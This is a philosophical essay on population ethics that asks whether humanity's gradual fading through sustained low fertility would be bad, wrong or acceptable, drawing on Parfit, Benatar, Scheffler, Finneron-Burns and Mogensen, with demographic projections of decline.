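# Should a species accept its own fading? Population ethics and the value of continued existence

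## What fading means and the ideas needed to judge it

Fading is the gradual end of a species without mass killing. A species may dwindle because too few young replace the old, or because its members choose to stop reproducing. It may also turn into something else or give way to another kind of being. Whether such an end would be bad is a question for population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of them, exist. Philosophers have discussed extinction mainly for humans, and often with nuclear war or another catastrophe in mind, so one has to work out which of their arguments also apply to fading.

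### A world that stops having children

Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no children. Nobody dies by violence, and a little over a century later the last person dies of old age. What, if anything, is bad about this?

Magnus Vinding (2022), writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, imagines a world in which everyone strongly prefers not to have children, nobody regrets that the species will end, and everyone thinks this ending is the morally best, or least bad, outcome available. Insentient robots can look after the old. He deliberately leaves out frustrated wishes, ignored consent and violent death, because the word "extinction" brings them to mind and someone who recoils from extinction may only be recoiling from them. Without them, Vinding finds it hard to say what is bad about the ending, and he points out that it also prevents the suffering that later generations would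 have experienced.

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (2017) imagines a similar case. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so would leave them unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. The last generation gains enormously. Parfit still thought the outcome would probably be very much worse than one with future people, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. No real decline would be as painless as either story, but the stories are useful because Parfit and Vinding could agree on every fact in them, including that no one is a victim, and still disagree about whether something has gone wrong.

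### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is the process by which a species ends, and being extinct is the state after its last member has died. In the childless world, going extinct takes about 120 years, roughly the length of the longest human life, while being extinct has no end. All human experience happens during the process, before the last person dies.

In *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, the blogger philosophersbeard thinks that people confuse the process of going extinct with the state of being extinct, much as Epicurus thought that they confuse dying with death. Disaster films add to the confusion. They have to show the process, because an empty planet is not very entertaining, and the audience goes home dreading the state. This plausibly explains how somebody could be confused, but it doesn't show that everyone who minds the state of being extinct is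 confused. Parfit, for example, objected to an empty future, but not because he imagined that it would be unpleasant to be there.

Roger Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from extinction itself. He finds it plausible that both would be bad for many people now alive, because their lives are good for them and, other things equal, longer is better. He thinks extinction might be good for someone in the last stages of an agonising illness. This reason for thinking extinction bad assumes that it cuts lives short. In the childless world everyone lives a full span, so anyone who still objects to the ending needs a different reason.

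Extinctions also differ in whether we leave successors. Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines terminal extinction as the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, and final extinction as terminal extinction that leaves no successors. The childless world ends in both. Terminal extinction can also happen without final extinction. In Torres's example, genetic engineers produce a new "posthuman" species over one or two generations, and the remaining *Homo sapiens* then die out. Intelligent machines could also be the successors.

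Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction yet want incompatible futures, because one uses "human" to mean only our species and the other includes whatever takes over from it. Writers also use different terms for the same idea. Under a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres uses "terminal extinction" for an end that leaves no successors, which the 2023 article calls "final."

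### Three families of views

Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad insofar as it makes people suffer or die early. They disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason.

On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad. A violent end is therefore terrible, but there is nothing to regret if a species ends because enough people decide against having children. One route to this view is the Narrow Telic Principle, which says that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. After the last death, there is no one for whom the absence of people could be worse. Parfit states this principle in order to reject it. He believed it was deeply mistaken, though he granted that the mistake isn't obvious.

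On a further-loss view, being extinct is bad in addition to anything bad that happened on the way there. Defenders disagree about what is lost, which may be the happiness of people who would have lived, the science and art they would have made, or the species itself. All of them can call the childless world a great loss and still concede that it harmed nobody.

Pro-extinctionists think extinction would be better than continued existence, usually because of suffering. Crisp says only that, with so much suffering on Earth, the value of the planet's continued existence is an open question, whereas a pro-extinctionist considers it settled. Häyry and Sukenick (2024) defend antinatalism, which assigns a negative value to reproduction, partly because they think it is wrong to bring about suffering that no meaning redeems. If everyone acted on this view, the species would end. Most pro-extinctionists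 also agree that suffering and early death are bad, so they recommend childlessness and condemn killing.

Calling a world without humanity "better" than ours is a weaker claim than calling it "good", because a person might think it less bad than ours but see nothing good in it. One commenter at Daily Nous complained that the survey blurred the two when it asked whether such a world would be good. Both opinions look rare among the general public. In the American and Chinese samples of *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, between 6.5% and 9.1% called extinction within a century a good outcome, and about two thirds called it bad.

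### Peace, 99% and 100%

The comparison that most later writers start from is older than the thousand-year case. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, set three outcomes side by side:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive;
3. a nuclear war that kills all of them.

Parfit assumed that each outcome is worse than the one before and asked which step down is bigger. He supposed that most people would choose the step from peace to the 99% war, but he thought the step from 99% to 100% "very much greater". His guess about most people has held up reasonably well. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that laypeople did not regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that humanity could recover from.

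In a world of eight billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest adds 80 million. On an equivalence view, if only early deaths count, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction. The ratio falls slightly if the last 80 million also suffer from knowing that they are the last, but their despair would have to be extraordinary to make the second step the worse of the two.

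Parfit says that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we take the past as 5,000 years and scale the whole possible history to one day, what has happened so far takes up about four tenths of a second. Humanity might live out the rest of that day after the 99% war, but not after the 100% war. Parfit names two different groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, which the end of humanity would vastly reduce. Others put little value on the mere sum and care about what Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, called the "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world), whose highest achievements probably lie ahead. So the ranking doesn't depend on being a utilitarian, but it does depend on the survivors recovering and on the long future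 being good on balance.

Not every further-loss view leads to Parfit's ranking. A person might count being extinct as a moderate loss and judge that 7.92 billion violent deaths are worse.

For a pro-extinctionist, a war that kills 100% of people is worse in one way than a war that kills 99%, because another 80 million people die. It is also better in one way, because it prevents all later human suffering. If that suffering outweighs the extra deaths, the war that leaves nobody is a better outcome than the war that leaves survivors. Most people would find this ranking strange, but it compares only outcomes, and a pro-extinctionist can still condemn anyone who would start either war.

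Fading involves no killing. If a childless world replaces the 100% war in Parfit's comparison, the equivalence theorist has nothing left to count against the childless world, yet nearly all of the loss that Parfit cared about remains. Sidgwick recognized this long before Parfit. When he called the destruction of mankind the greatest of conceivable crimes, a claim Parfit cites, he was thinking of a universal refusal to have children.

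### Value, obligation and the lives in question

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It doesn't determine what anyone must do. For instance, most people think it would be better if a well-off person gave the small sum that would save a distant child's life, but that failing to give it isn't wrong.

Parfit takes that example from the philosopher David Boonin, who emphasizes the difference between judging outcomes and judging acts. Boonin rejects the Narrow Telic Principle, which is about outcomes, but accepts its counterpart about acts, the Narrow Deontic Principle that an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. Someone who holds both views could say that the childless world is a far worse outcome than its alternative, but that nobody in it did anything wrong. Parfit rejects both principles.

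The gap also affects one of Vinding's arguments, which involves a button that would force the people of his childless world to reproduce. Pressing it is the only way to bring about a vast and happy future population. In a harsher version, the button would also make everyone now alive suffer intensely for a large part of their lives. A consequentialist judges acts by how good their outcomes are. One who highly values creating happy lives must either press the button or accept that the wishes of one generation outweigh countless happy generations.

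This seems a real dilemma for consequentialists, but it is less troubling for anyone who separates value from obligation. Most people would refuse to take a stranger's kidney by force to save a life, and they don't conclude that the life was worth little. Similarly, someone can refuse to press the button and still think the unlived future would have been enormously valuable.

Judging that future also requires a way to assess how well lives go. Lifetime welfare is how well a life goes as a whole for the one who lives it. A woman who has two years of severe pain but seventy years of love and absorbing work has high lifetime welfare. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit leaves open whether welfare consists of happiness or "whatever else makes life worth living".

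The zero level is the line above which a life is worth living. An infant who lives for a few days in agony has a life below it. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, borrows Parfit's descriptions of lives just above it. In some, the ecstasies barely outweigh the agonies. In others, nothing is very bad and the good things amount to potatoes and piped music. If the lives that fading prevents would have been below zero, the childless world has spared people from bad lives. If they would have been above it, there may be a loss, and its size depends on how one adds lives together. Population axiologies, such as the total and average views, disagree about how to do this. Calling a life worth living doesn't by itself imply that never existing would have been worse for the person who lives it. Parfit thought that it would not have been worse for such a person,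 but that the world could still be worse without people.

Judging fading also requires deciding whose lives count. A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. A driver may swerve for the sake of a dog in the road, but not for the sake of a cardboard box. Vinding made his robots insentient because, if they could suffer or enjoy things, their lives would matter after the last human died, as animals' lives will in any case.

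### Inevitable, permissible, desirable

Accepting the end of a species can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Accepting our fading can mean accepting that the end is inevitable. Daily Nous introduces its survey by saying that humanity will almost certainly end eventually, and philosophersbeard is even more certain, adding only that the end needn't be violent. A commenter at Daily Nous objected that the end is not nearly certain if one of the Abrahamic religions is true; another replied that Christian accounts of eternal life look like an end of humanity anyway. Even if the end is certain, that doesn't settle whether it should come in a century or in a billion years, just as a patient's mortality doesn't show that she may as well skip her antibiotics. Parfit's 99% comparison is entirely about the years between an early end and a late one.

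To accept an end as permissible is to claim that people do no wrong in letting the species stop. This claim needs an argument, perhaps that no one has a duty to have children or, as Boonin thinks, that an act that is worse for nobody cannot be wrong. A person can accept fading in this sense and still be heartbroken about it.

Accepting fading as desirable means judging that it would be better than continuing, which requires some account of what continuing would be like. The familiar reason for this judgment is pessimism about human life. Michael Da Silva gives another, arguing that even if lost future welfare is what makes extinction bad, large enough gains to the present generation could make up for that loss.

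In Parfit's case, each member of the last generation lives a thousand years. If there are eight billion of them, they live eight trillion years in total, the same as an ordinary population that stays at eight billion for a thousand years. So on a plain sum of equally good years, the long-lived last generation only matches a thousand more years of normal history, and falls short of Parfit's billion years by a factor of a million. Da Silva thinks that, in certain circumstances, some plausible ways of calculating favour an earlier end even over a long future at a high level of wellbeing. A plain sum would support that conclusion only if the gains were much larger than a thousand-year life or the future were much shorter.

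## Describing what ends, how it ends and what would happen instead

Parfit and Da Silva both weigh an early end against a longer future. Doing this for a fading species requires saying what ends, how fast it ends and what would happen otherwise. People who agree on the facts about a fading can still reach different verdicts because they answer one of these questions differently.

### What "humanity" refers to

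Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, imagines a future with no human organisms but many billions of emulated minds. These minds run on computers and derive from scans of human beings made long before, and each still has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many people would find this very different from what they usually picture as human extinction.

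Whether humanity survives depends on what counts as humanity. It could be a biological taxon, such as the species *Homo sapiens* or the genus *Homo*, or all beings whose minds and bodies resemble ours, or whoever descends from us through changes we could endorse, especially changes in values. Mogensen thinks the choice depends on why one cares about survival. If the aim is to conserve something valuable that already exists, resemblance is the natural test, and radically alien descendants don't count. Resemblance matters much less if the aim is for good values to govern the future. Our own values are no doubt badly mistaken in places, but starting from them might still offer a better chance of that than leaving the future to nature or to whichever species takes over next.

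On the biological reading, the emulated minds are not human, however well they live. On the resemblance reading they probably are, although someone who thinks flesh matters could deny that a virtual body resembles a real one. On the endorsement reading, humanity has continued if people chose to be scanned and the copies kept or improved on their values. It has not continued if a company scanned its workers and, while leaving their sense of humour intact, removed their wish to do anything but work.

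Suppose that nobody builds anything, and that our descendants slowly evolve into a species that could not interbreed with us. Every child belongs to the same species as its parents, and nobody dies of anything unusual. If humanity is *Homo sapiens*, it has still gone extinct at some point (a terminal but not a final extinction, in Torres's terms), but if it is the genus *Homo*, it may well have survived. It is hard to believe that the value of this outcome depends much on whether we define humanity as a species or a genus. Resemblance, at least, comes in degrees, so if humanity is defined by resemblance to us, it would fade out gradually as that resemblance did.

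The endorsement reading is harder to apply here, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which needn't be anything we admire. A line that became wiser and kinder would pass the test however strange it looked, but one that became numerous and stupid would fail. It is also unclear whose endorsement counts, since each generation might approve of the next small change even though the first generation would have been appalled by the last. Many of our own ancestors would have been appalled by us, which is a reason not to give the first generation a veto. Mogensen's condition that descendants become alien "for the right reasons" helps only as far as we can say which reasons are right.

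### Finneron-Burns's account

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that philosophers use the word in several ways, partly because they build their reasons for valuing humanity into its definition. She starts from the dictionary meaning, all living human beings taken together. On this meaning humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies, just as the dodo ended with the last dodo. She then describes three cases in which people remain but humanity seems to be over:

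- A catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can't rebuild the population.
- A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language.
- Everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government.

A total utilitarian would prefer the surviving couple to nobody, provided their lives were good. Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about extinction would be reassured to hear that a few happy people had survived.

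Other definitions allow humanity to outlive every human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, would include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Finneron-Burns replies that these writers don't seem concerned about humans, only about what humans can do. She proposes that humanity is human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. All three of her cases then count as the end of humanity, and so does replacement by uploaded minds or artificial intelligence, even if the machines can do everything we can. She accepts that, on this definition, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction.

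Her definition has an odd result in the case of universal misery. Humanity could be extinct while eight billion people were alive, and it would come back if their grandchildren overthrew the tyranny. It seems clearer to say that humanity had survived throughout but its survival had stopped being good. Finneron-Burns recognises this alternative when she asks whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or only what gives it value.

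Slow evolution is also awkward for her definition. She uses "human" for members of *Homo sapiens*, so humanity would end if we evolved into a new species. Yet she presumes in a footnote that most scholars of existential risk wouldn't think it particularly bad if we evolved into another *Homo* species, and she takes this to suggest that people don't really care about preserving the species itself. If a definition should reflect what people value, it should arguably include our evolved descendants.

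The surviving couple is the most useful case for thinking about fading, because a dwindling species passes through small numbers before it dies out. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without making another, but trees die, so a forest lasts only if new trees grow. There is no exact number of trees below which a forest stops being one. Similarly, if humanity needs enough people to sustain a culture, a fading has no exact end date, and humanity could end centuries before the last person dies.

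### How fast the numbers could fall

Replacement level is the number of children per woman at which each generation is as large as the last. The usual figure is 2.1 rather than 2 because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys are born than girls.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. The UN published no new edition in 2026 because budget cuts pushed the next one into 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter article. In its press release, the UN (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion in 2100. By then it would be shrinking by about 0.1% a year, according to IPS Noticias' *Ignorar las realidades demográficas* (2026).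 At that rate, the population would take almost 700 years to halve.

Population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because the large generations already born go on to have children. Demographers call this momentum. In the UN figures that [Re]Group cites, world fertility drops below replacement in 2036, but population peaks almost fifty years later.

Newer data suggest that both dates may be too late. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjusted the UN's figures for recent birth registrations. They put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19, against a global replacement rate that they estimate at 2.20. They acknowledge that this gap is within measurement error, and care more about the direction. If current trends continue,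 they expect world population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, close to the UN's low scenario. Some national rates have fallen very fast. The Philippine rate fell from 2.7 in 2017 to 1.7 in 2025, according to survey figures in *UN agency* (2026), and Thailand's was 0.87 in 2025.

None of this amounts to extinction. The species would fade away only if fertility stayed below replacement for many generations after the population peaks, and no data from this century can show that it will. One can only calculate how long the decline would take if it did.

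Take a rate of 1.4 children per woman. The UN calls anything lower "ultra-low", and Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* lists China, Italy, South Korea and Spain among the countries already there. Türkiye, at 1.42 in 2025 according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*, is almost exactly at the line. If the whole world had this rate, each generation would be 1.4 / 2.1, or two thirds, the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion, the population after *n* generations is

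8,000,000,000 × (2/3)ⁿ

To fall to 10,000, the population has to shrink by a factor of 800,000. This takes ln(800,000) / ln(1.5) ≈ 33.5 generations, or roughly 1,000 years at 30 years per generation. Getting from 10,000 people to one would take about another 700 years at the same rate, but in such a small population, accidents and a shortage of partners would probably cause extinction sooner.

In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) reach a much earlier date, 2394. They use the US Census Bureau's estimates of world population by five-year age group in 2019 and 2024. To find the share of people who survive from one age group to the next, they divide the size of each group in 2024 by the size of the group five years younger in 2019. For example, the world had 673.6 million children under five in 2019 and 667.8 million aged five to nine in 2024, so about 99.1% survived.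 They hold these survival rates fixed.

For births, Swanson and Tayman use the child-adult ratio, the number of children under five divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44. The ratio fell by 7.5% over the five years, from 0.197 to 0.183, and they assume it falls by another 7.5% in every later five-year period. The table compares their result with the simple calculation at a fixed 1.4 children per woman.

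| Year | Fertility fixed at 1.4 | Child-adult ratio falling 7.5% every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 billion | 8.1 billion |
| 2124 | 2.1 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 2224 | 540 million | 17 million |
| 2324 | 140 million | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 54 million | 0 |

The fixed-rate population is smaller at first because that calculation ignores momentum and starts at 1.4 immediately. It is larger later because the birth rate in Swanson and Tayman's projection never stops falling. In the year when the last person dies in their projection, the fixed-rate world still has about as many people as Italy has today. A drop of 7.5% every five years halves the ratio about every 44 years. If births per woman fall at the same rate, they go from about 2.3 now to about 0.1 in two centuries, or one child for every ten women.

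Swanson and Tayman consider it implausible that fertility in low-fertility countries will rise back above replacement. Even if they are right, their date depends on the much stronger assumption that fertility has no floor. They extend a five-year change over 370 years, and those five years included the Covid-19 pandemic. With UN data for 2020 to 2025, the same method gives 2430. They say that the projection is deterministic, meaning it doesn't account for uncertainty, and they recommend testing other paths for births and deaths.

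The thousand-year figure isn't a forecast either, because it assumes that 34 generations in a row will have the fertility of present-day Türkiye, whatever happens to medicine, work, religion and family life. It also ignores differences between families. If the wish for many children passes even partly from parents to children, people who have it will make up a growing share of each generation, and average fertility should eventually rise. Small changes in the assumed rate also change the figure greatly. In the UN's medium projection, world fertility is about 1.84 children per woman in 2100. If it stayed there, each generation would be about 88% the size of the last, and the fall from 10.2 billion people to 10,000 would take more than 3,000 years.

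Swanson and Tayman also modeled a world with no births after 2024. By 2089 everyone still alive is at least 65, and the last person dies by 2134, assuming nobody lives past 110. They suspect humanity would actually end much closer to 2089, since there would be almost nobody left to look after the old.

Apart from that extreme case, fading is slow enough for the definition of humanity to matter. Mogensen points out that the sooner extinction happens, the less likely we are to meet hard cases. If a pandemic killed everyone next year, humanity would have ended on almost any definition. A decline over a thousand years leaves time for people to copy minds onto computers or redesign their children, so a shortage of births could lead to humanity's replacement.

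### What the alternative should be

Someone might argue that extinction is never much of a loss, because the most similar alternative is hardly any better. If the cause had not wiped us out when it did, it would probably have done so soon afterwards.

Mogensen answers this with an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A young woman absent-mindedly steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. To measure her loss, we compare her actual life with the life she would have had if she hadn't died that day. McMahan proposes that we imagine that life by removing the collision altogether, keeping her life up to that day as unchanged as possible, and asking how it would have continued. If we kept the collision and changed only its outcome, she would survive with terrible injuries and die a few weeks later, and we would wrongly conclude that she had lost only a few bad weeks.

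Mogensen applies the same method to extinction. If an engineered virus kills everyone in 2060, the relevant alternative is a world without the virus. It is not a world in which the virus spares a few thousand people who starve by 2065, or one in which survivors live on for ages in the ruins of a civilisation that never recovers.

Because low fertility has no moment of impact, it is especially tempting to imagine that the alternative to fading is only a later end. If one generation at replacement level were added to the thousand-year decline, the end would come about thirty years later, and very little is lost by fading compared with that. If the cause of the low fertility were removed instead, humanity may survive for Parfit's billion years.

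But sometimes we can't imagine the cause away without also changing much of the past. McMahan considers a person who dies of an illness that had already made her life worse for many years. Without the illness, her life would have been very different, so it is unclear what to compare her death with. Mogensen sees a parallel in climate change. Existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure already puts the 1.5°C target out of reach, so imagining a world with no warming would change too much of the past. He finds it much harder to say how much warming the right alternative should include.

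Fading seems more like the illness than the bus. Swanson and Tayman, drawing on the science writer Henry Gee, list the empowerment of women, better contraception and the cost of raising children among the causes of decline. Without the first two over the past sixty years, today's people would be very different, and few would want to undo those changes. A more reasonable alternative keeps both and supposes that, from now on, people want and can afford slightly more than two children on average. The alternative must also specify a population size, because a world that settles at eight billion people will contain eight times as many lives as one that settles at one billion for the same length of time.

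Such a recovery may be unlikely, as IPS Noticias gives governments little chance of restoring the demographic patterns of the recent past. The low odds matter for policy, but they don't make the loss smaller, just as a death from an incurable disease is no less bad because doctors couldn't prevent it.

The comparison would be very different if the only way to avoid fading were to force people to have children, as with Vinding's button. Two people could agree completely about how good each possible world would be and still disagree about fading. One may call it a tragedy because she is comparing it with a world where people freely have enough children, while the other may call it a loss worth accepting for women's freedom because he is comparing it with a world of forced births.

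## Counting the losses of the last generations

The last generations of a fading species can be badly off even though nobody kills them. The old may have no one to care for them, and people of any age may find fewer things worth doing. Even someone who believes that people who are never born lose nothing can count these as harms.

### Workers, children and the old

The material burden depends largely on how many workers there are for each person who doesn't work. In a simple model, everyone lives to 85 and works from 20 to 65, and all age groups start at the same size. There are then 44 people under 20 and 44 over 65 for every 100 workers. If fertility falls to 1.4 children per woman and stays there, these numbers eventually settle at 28 young and 68 old. The number of old people per 100 workers rises by about half, but the total number of dependants rises only from 89 to 96 because there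 are fewer children.

Once this ratio settles, it doesn't get worse from one generation to the next, but other burdens grow as the population falls. A town's water network may cost about the same to maintain after half the households have gone, so the remaining households must each pay about twice as much or lose the service. A world of a few thousand people would struggle to train heart surgeons.

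If births stopped altogether, the burden would come late and then grow very quickly.

| Years after the last birth | People under 20 per 100 workers | People over 65 per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 20 | 0 | 44 |
| 45 | 0 | 100 |
| 55 | 0 | 200 |
| 60 | 0 | 400 |
| 65 | 0 | no workers left |

For the first 20 years the workers' task gets easier, since the last children are growing up and no more are coming. Even after 45 years there is only one old person per worker, not much higher than the ratio of dependants to workers at the start. The collapse comes in the 20 years after that. If this world began with eight billion people, about 1.9 billion would still be alive when the last worker turned 65. Many would no doubt carry on working, but that might give them only another ten years.

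### Benatar on a phased end

The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity ended, but he counts the suffering of the last people as a real harm of extinction. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure that coming into existence is always a harm. He also imagines the last people having nobody to grow their food, keep order, run the hospitals or bury the dead, though he finds it hard to know whether they would suffer more than a great many people do in every generation.

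One way to reduce these losses is to phase the end, so that each generation has fewer children than the last and few people live through the final stage. But births would then have to continue for a while, and on Benatar's view every new person is harmed, partly for the benefit of people who already exist. He thinks this could be defensible if it prevented more harm than it caused. Someone who puts rights first may reject it even then, because the new people never agreed to care for anyone.

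The numbers make this exchange look worse for Benatar. At 1.4 children per woman, the model population would produce about 5.6 billion more people before it disappeared, roughly three for each of the 1.9 billion people whom an immediate stop would leave without workers. At 0.7 children per woman, it would produce only 1.4 billion more, but there would be about 134 old people for every 100 workers once the age structure had settled. A faster phase-out therefore creates fewer people, but each of them has to work harder. If most lives are worth living, however, the extra births are not a harm, and slow fading is clearly better than a sudden stop.

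Benatar also points out that there will be a last generation whenever humanity ends. People who have children to avoid being the last generation pass that hardship on to others, unless they use the extra time to make the ending easier. The hardship is therefore a good reason to plan the end carefully, but a much weaker one to keep postponing it.

### Scheffler's infertile world

Even if machines grew the food and nursed the old, the last people might still lose something important, according to the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. Few of us would be indifferent to this just because we wouldn't be there.

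Much of our horror at the asteroid comes from the early deaths of people we love. To exclude these deaths, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years but everyone can still live a full life. He finds it plausible that apathy and despair would be widespread in such a world. People would see less reason to do many of the things they now do, care less about how they went, and doubt that they were worth doing. He calls this prediction the afterlife conjecture.

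Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about this and most people carry on with their work. In the infertile world, the same people die at the same ages, and the only difference is that no new people are born. If that would be a catastrophe for us, then in one respect the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival. Scheffler means mainly that our ability to care about other things depends more on their existence than on our survival, but he also says he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person left.

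Scheffler argues that fear of growing old without carers would not fully explain the distress of people in the infertile world. He grants some merit to the objection that it would. The youngest would have nobody to support them, so they would be less willing to support their elders, and the trouble would spread upwards through the generations. But if this were the whole explanation, "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" would allow people to face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths, and he finds that incredible. He also doubts that people who had known from childhood that they were the last would be spared this distress. They might just lack confidence in their activities from the start.

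The novel is weak evidence on this point. James's characters hoard goods because they know that no younger generation will look after them, so her story mixes the despair that interests Scheffler with ordinary fear about old age. He says himself that her speculations have no special authority. Infertility in the novel also comes as an unwanted shock, while a species that fades by choice may contain many people who don't mind.

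### Activities that would lose their point

Scheffler's clearest example of a threatened activity is cancer research. Success may be decades away, and most of its value lies in helping many people over a long time. The same is true of much other science and of many efforts to reform institutions. Projects to keep a nation or a tradition going would also be bound to fail.

Yet cancer research would remain more worthwhile in an infertile world than under the asteroid. Cancer is mainly a disease of old age, and the last people would still grow old, so a treatment that was 15 years away would be well worth having. It would not be worth designing a bridge to stand for 200 years or planting slow-growing oaks for timber, because nobody would be left to enjoy the long-term benefits.

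Other activities depend much less on the future. Scheffler thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would remain very important, though friends often draw on shared interests that might fade. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game, so the end of humanity can't make it matter less. But people may enjoy games as a rest from things that matter, and that rest would be less attractive if few such things remained.

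What musicians lose may depend on why they make music. A composer who hopes that audiences will discover her in a century has lost what she was working for, but four friends who play quartets on Sunday evenings seem to have lost nothing. Scheffler suspects that even they might be affected, because we may think of a good human life as having a place in a long chain of generations. He extends the suggestion to reading novels and eating excellent meals, though it is harder to believe about meals than about cancer research, and he admits that some people will find it implausible.

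The philosopher Susan Wolf doubts that the despair would be justified, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures. She expects people to be disoriented at first but sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still create beautiful things, become wiser and help one another.

Wolf is talking about how people ought to react, whereas the afterlife conjecture is about how they would react. Scheffler also distinguishes the two. He thinks we take the value of our activities to depend on later generations actually existing, but he allows that we could be wrong. He doesn't think we would be wrong about cancer research and similar projects, but he is less certain about a historian who loses interest in Bulgarian military history. So Wolf and Scheffler disagree mostly about scholarship,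 art and everyday pleasures, where Wolf seems to have the better case. A life has room for only a few projects anyway, and someone who would have spent hers building bridges could spend it on friends, gardens and the care of the old without obviously living a worse life.

Harry Frankfurt, another of the commentators covered in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asks whether our wish for humanity to continue is as altruistic as Scheffler implies. He suggests that we may have the wish only because of natural selection. That might make it less admirable, but it wouldn't hurt any less to have the wish frustrated, just as an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't comfort a bereaved parent. Frankfurt's suggestion matters more for people who lack the wish, because if evolution alone explains it, they aren't failing to notice anything.

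The philosopher Mark Johnston raises a different worry. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that if Scheffler is right, life is a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Each generation's life would have meaning only because another generation came after it. But there will be a last generation, and if its life has no meaning, it is unclear how it could have given meaning to the one before.

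Scheffler can avoid this result because he doesn't require an endless future. He discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks we can stay untroubled as long as we expect humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period after we die. He has no firm explanation for this, but suggests that we don't know how to think about such long stretches of time.

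This is good news for a species that fades slowly. In the thousand-year decline at 1.4 children per woman, most generations would have centuries of human life ahead of them. If the population collapsed when it reached 10,000, only about 40,000 people would be alive a century before that. They might feel much as Scheffler predicts, but in James's world everyone alive feels that way. Until quite late, people in a fading world could also decide to have more children, so they would have no reason to treat every long project as doomed.

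### What individuals could reasonably reject

Even a severe loss doesn't show that anyone acted wrongly. Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) applies contractualism, a moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, to this issue. On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The objection has to come from an individual's own point of view, so one can't add up many small complaints or complain on behalf of the universe.

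Finneron-Burns considers four things that might be wrong with extinction:

1. It stops millions of people from being born.
2. It brings rational life and civilisation to an end.
3. It makes people who already exist suffer or die.
4. It causes them psychological trauma.

She argues that only suffering, death and psychological trauma count. People who are never born cannot be worse off, so they have no complaint for the theory to consider. The end of civilisation may be a great pity, but that alone doesn't burden anyone. A woman who is heartbroken because nobody will read Homer again does have a complaint, but it is about her heartbreak. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reject the exclusion of the unborn, arguing that nothing in contractualism itself prevents people who might exist from having a claim to exist.

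If Finneron-Burns is right, whether extinction is wrong depends largely on how it comes about. Killing everyone painlessly in their sleep would be wrong, because each victim could object to losing the rest of her life. Secretly sterilising everyone would shorten no lives, but it could devastate people who wanted children. If everyone freely decides to have no children and is at peace with that, nobody has either complaint. A contractualist could then hold that the extinction is not wrong, even though it prevents as many births as the sterilisation would.

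Real fading would probably fall between these cases. Many people might want two children but have one because they can't afford a larger home. Nobody forces them, but they could still reasonably reject a principle that let governments ignore their difficulty when it would be cheap to help. Their objection would be that they missed out on the family they wanted, and it need not depend on whether the species survives.

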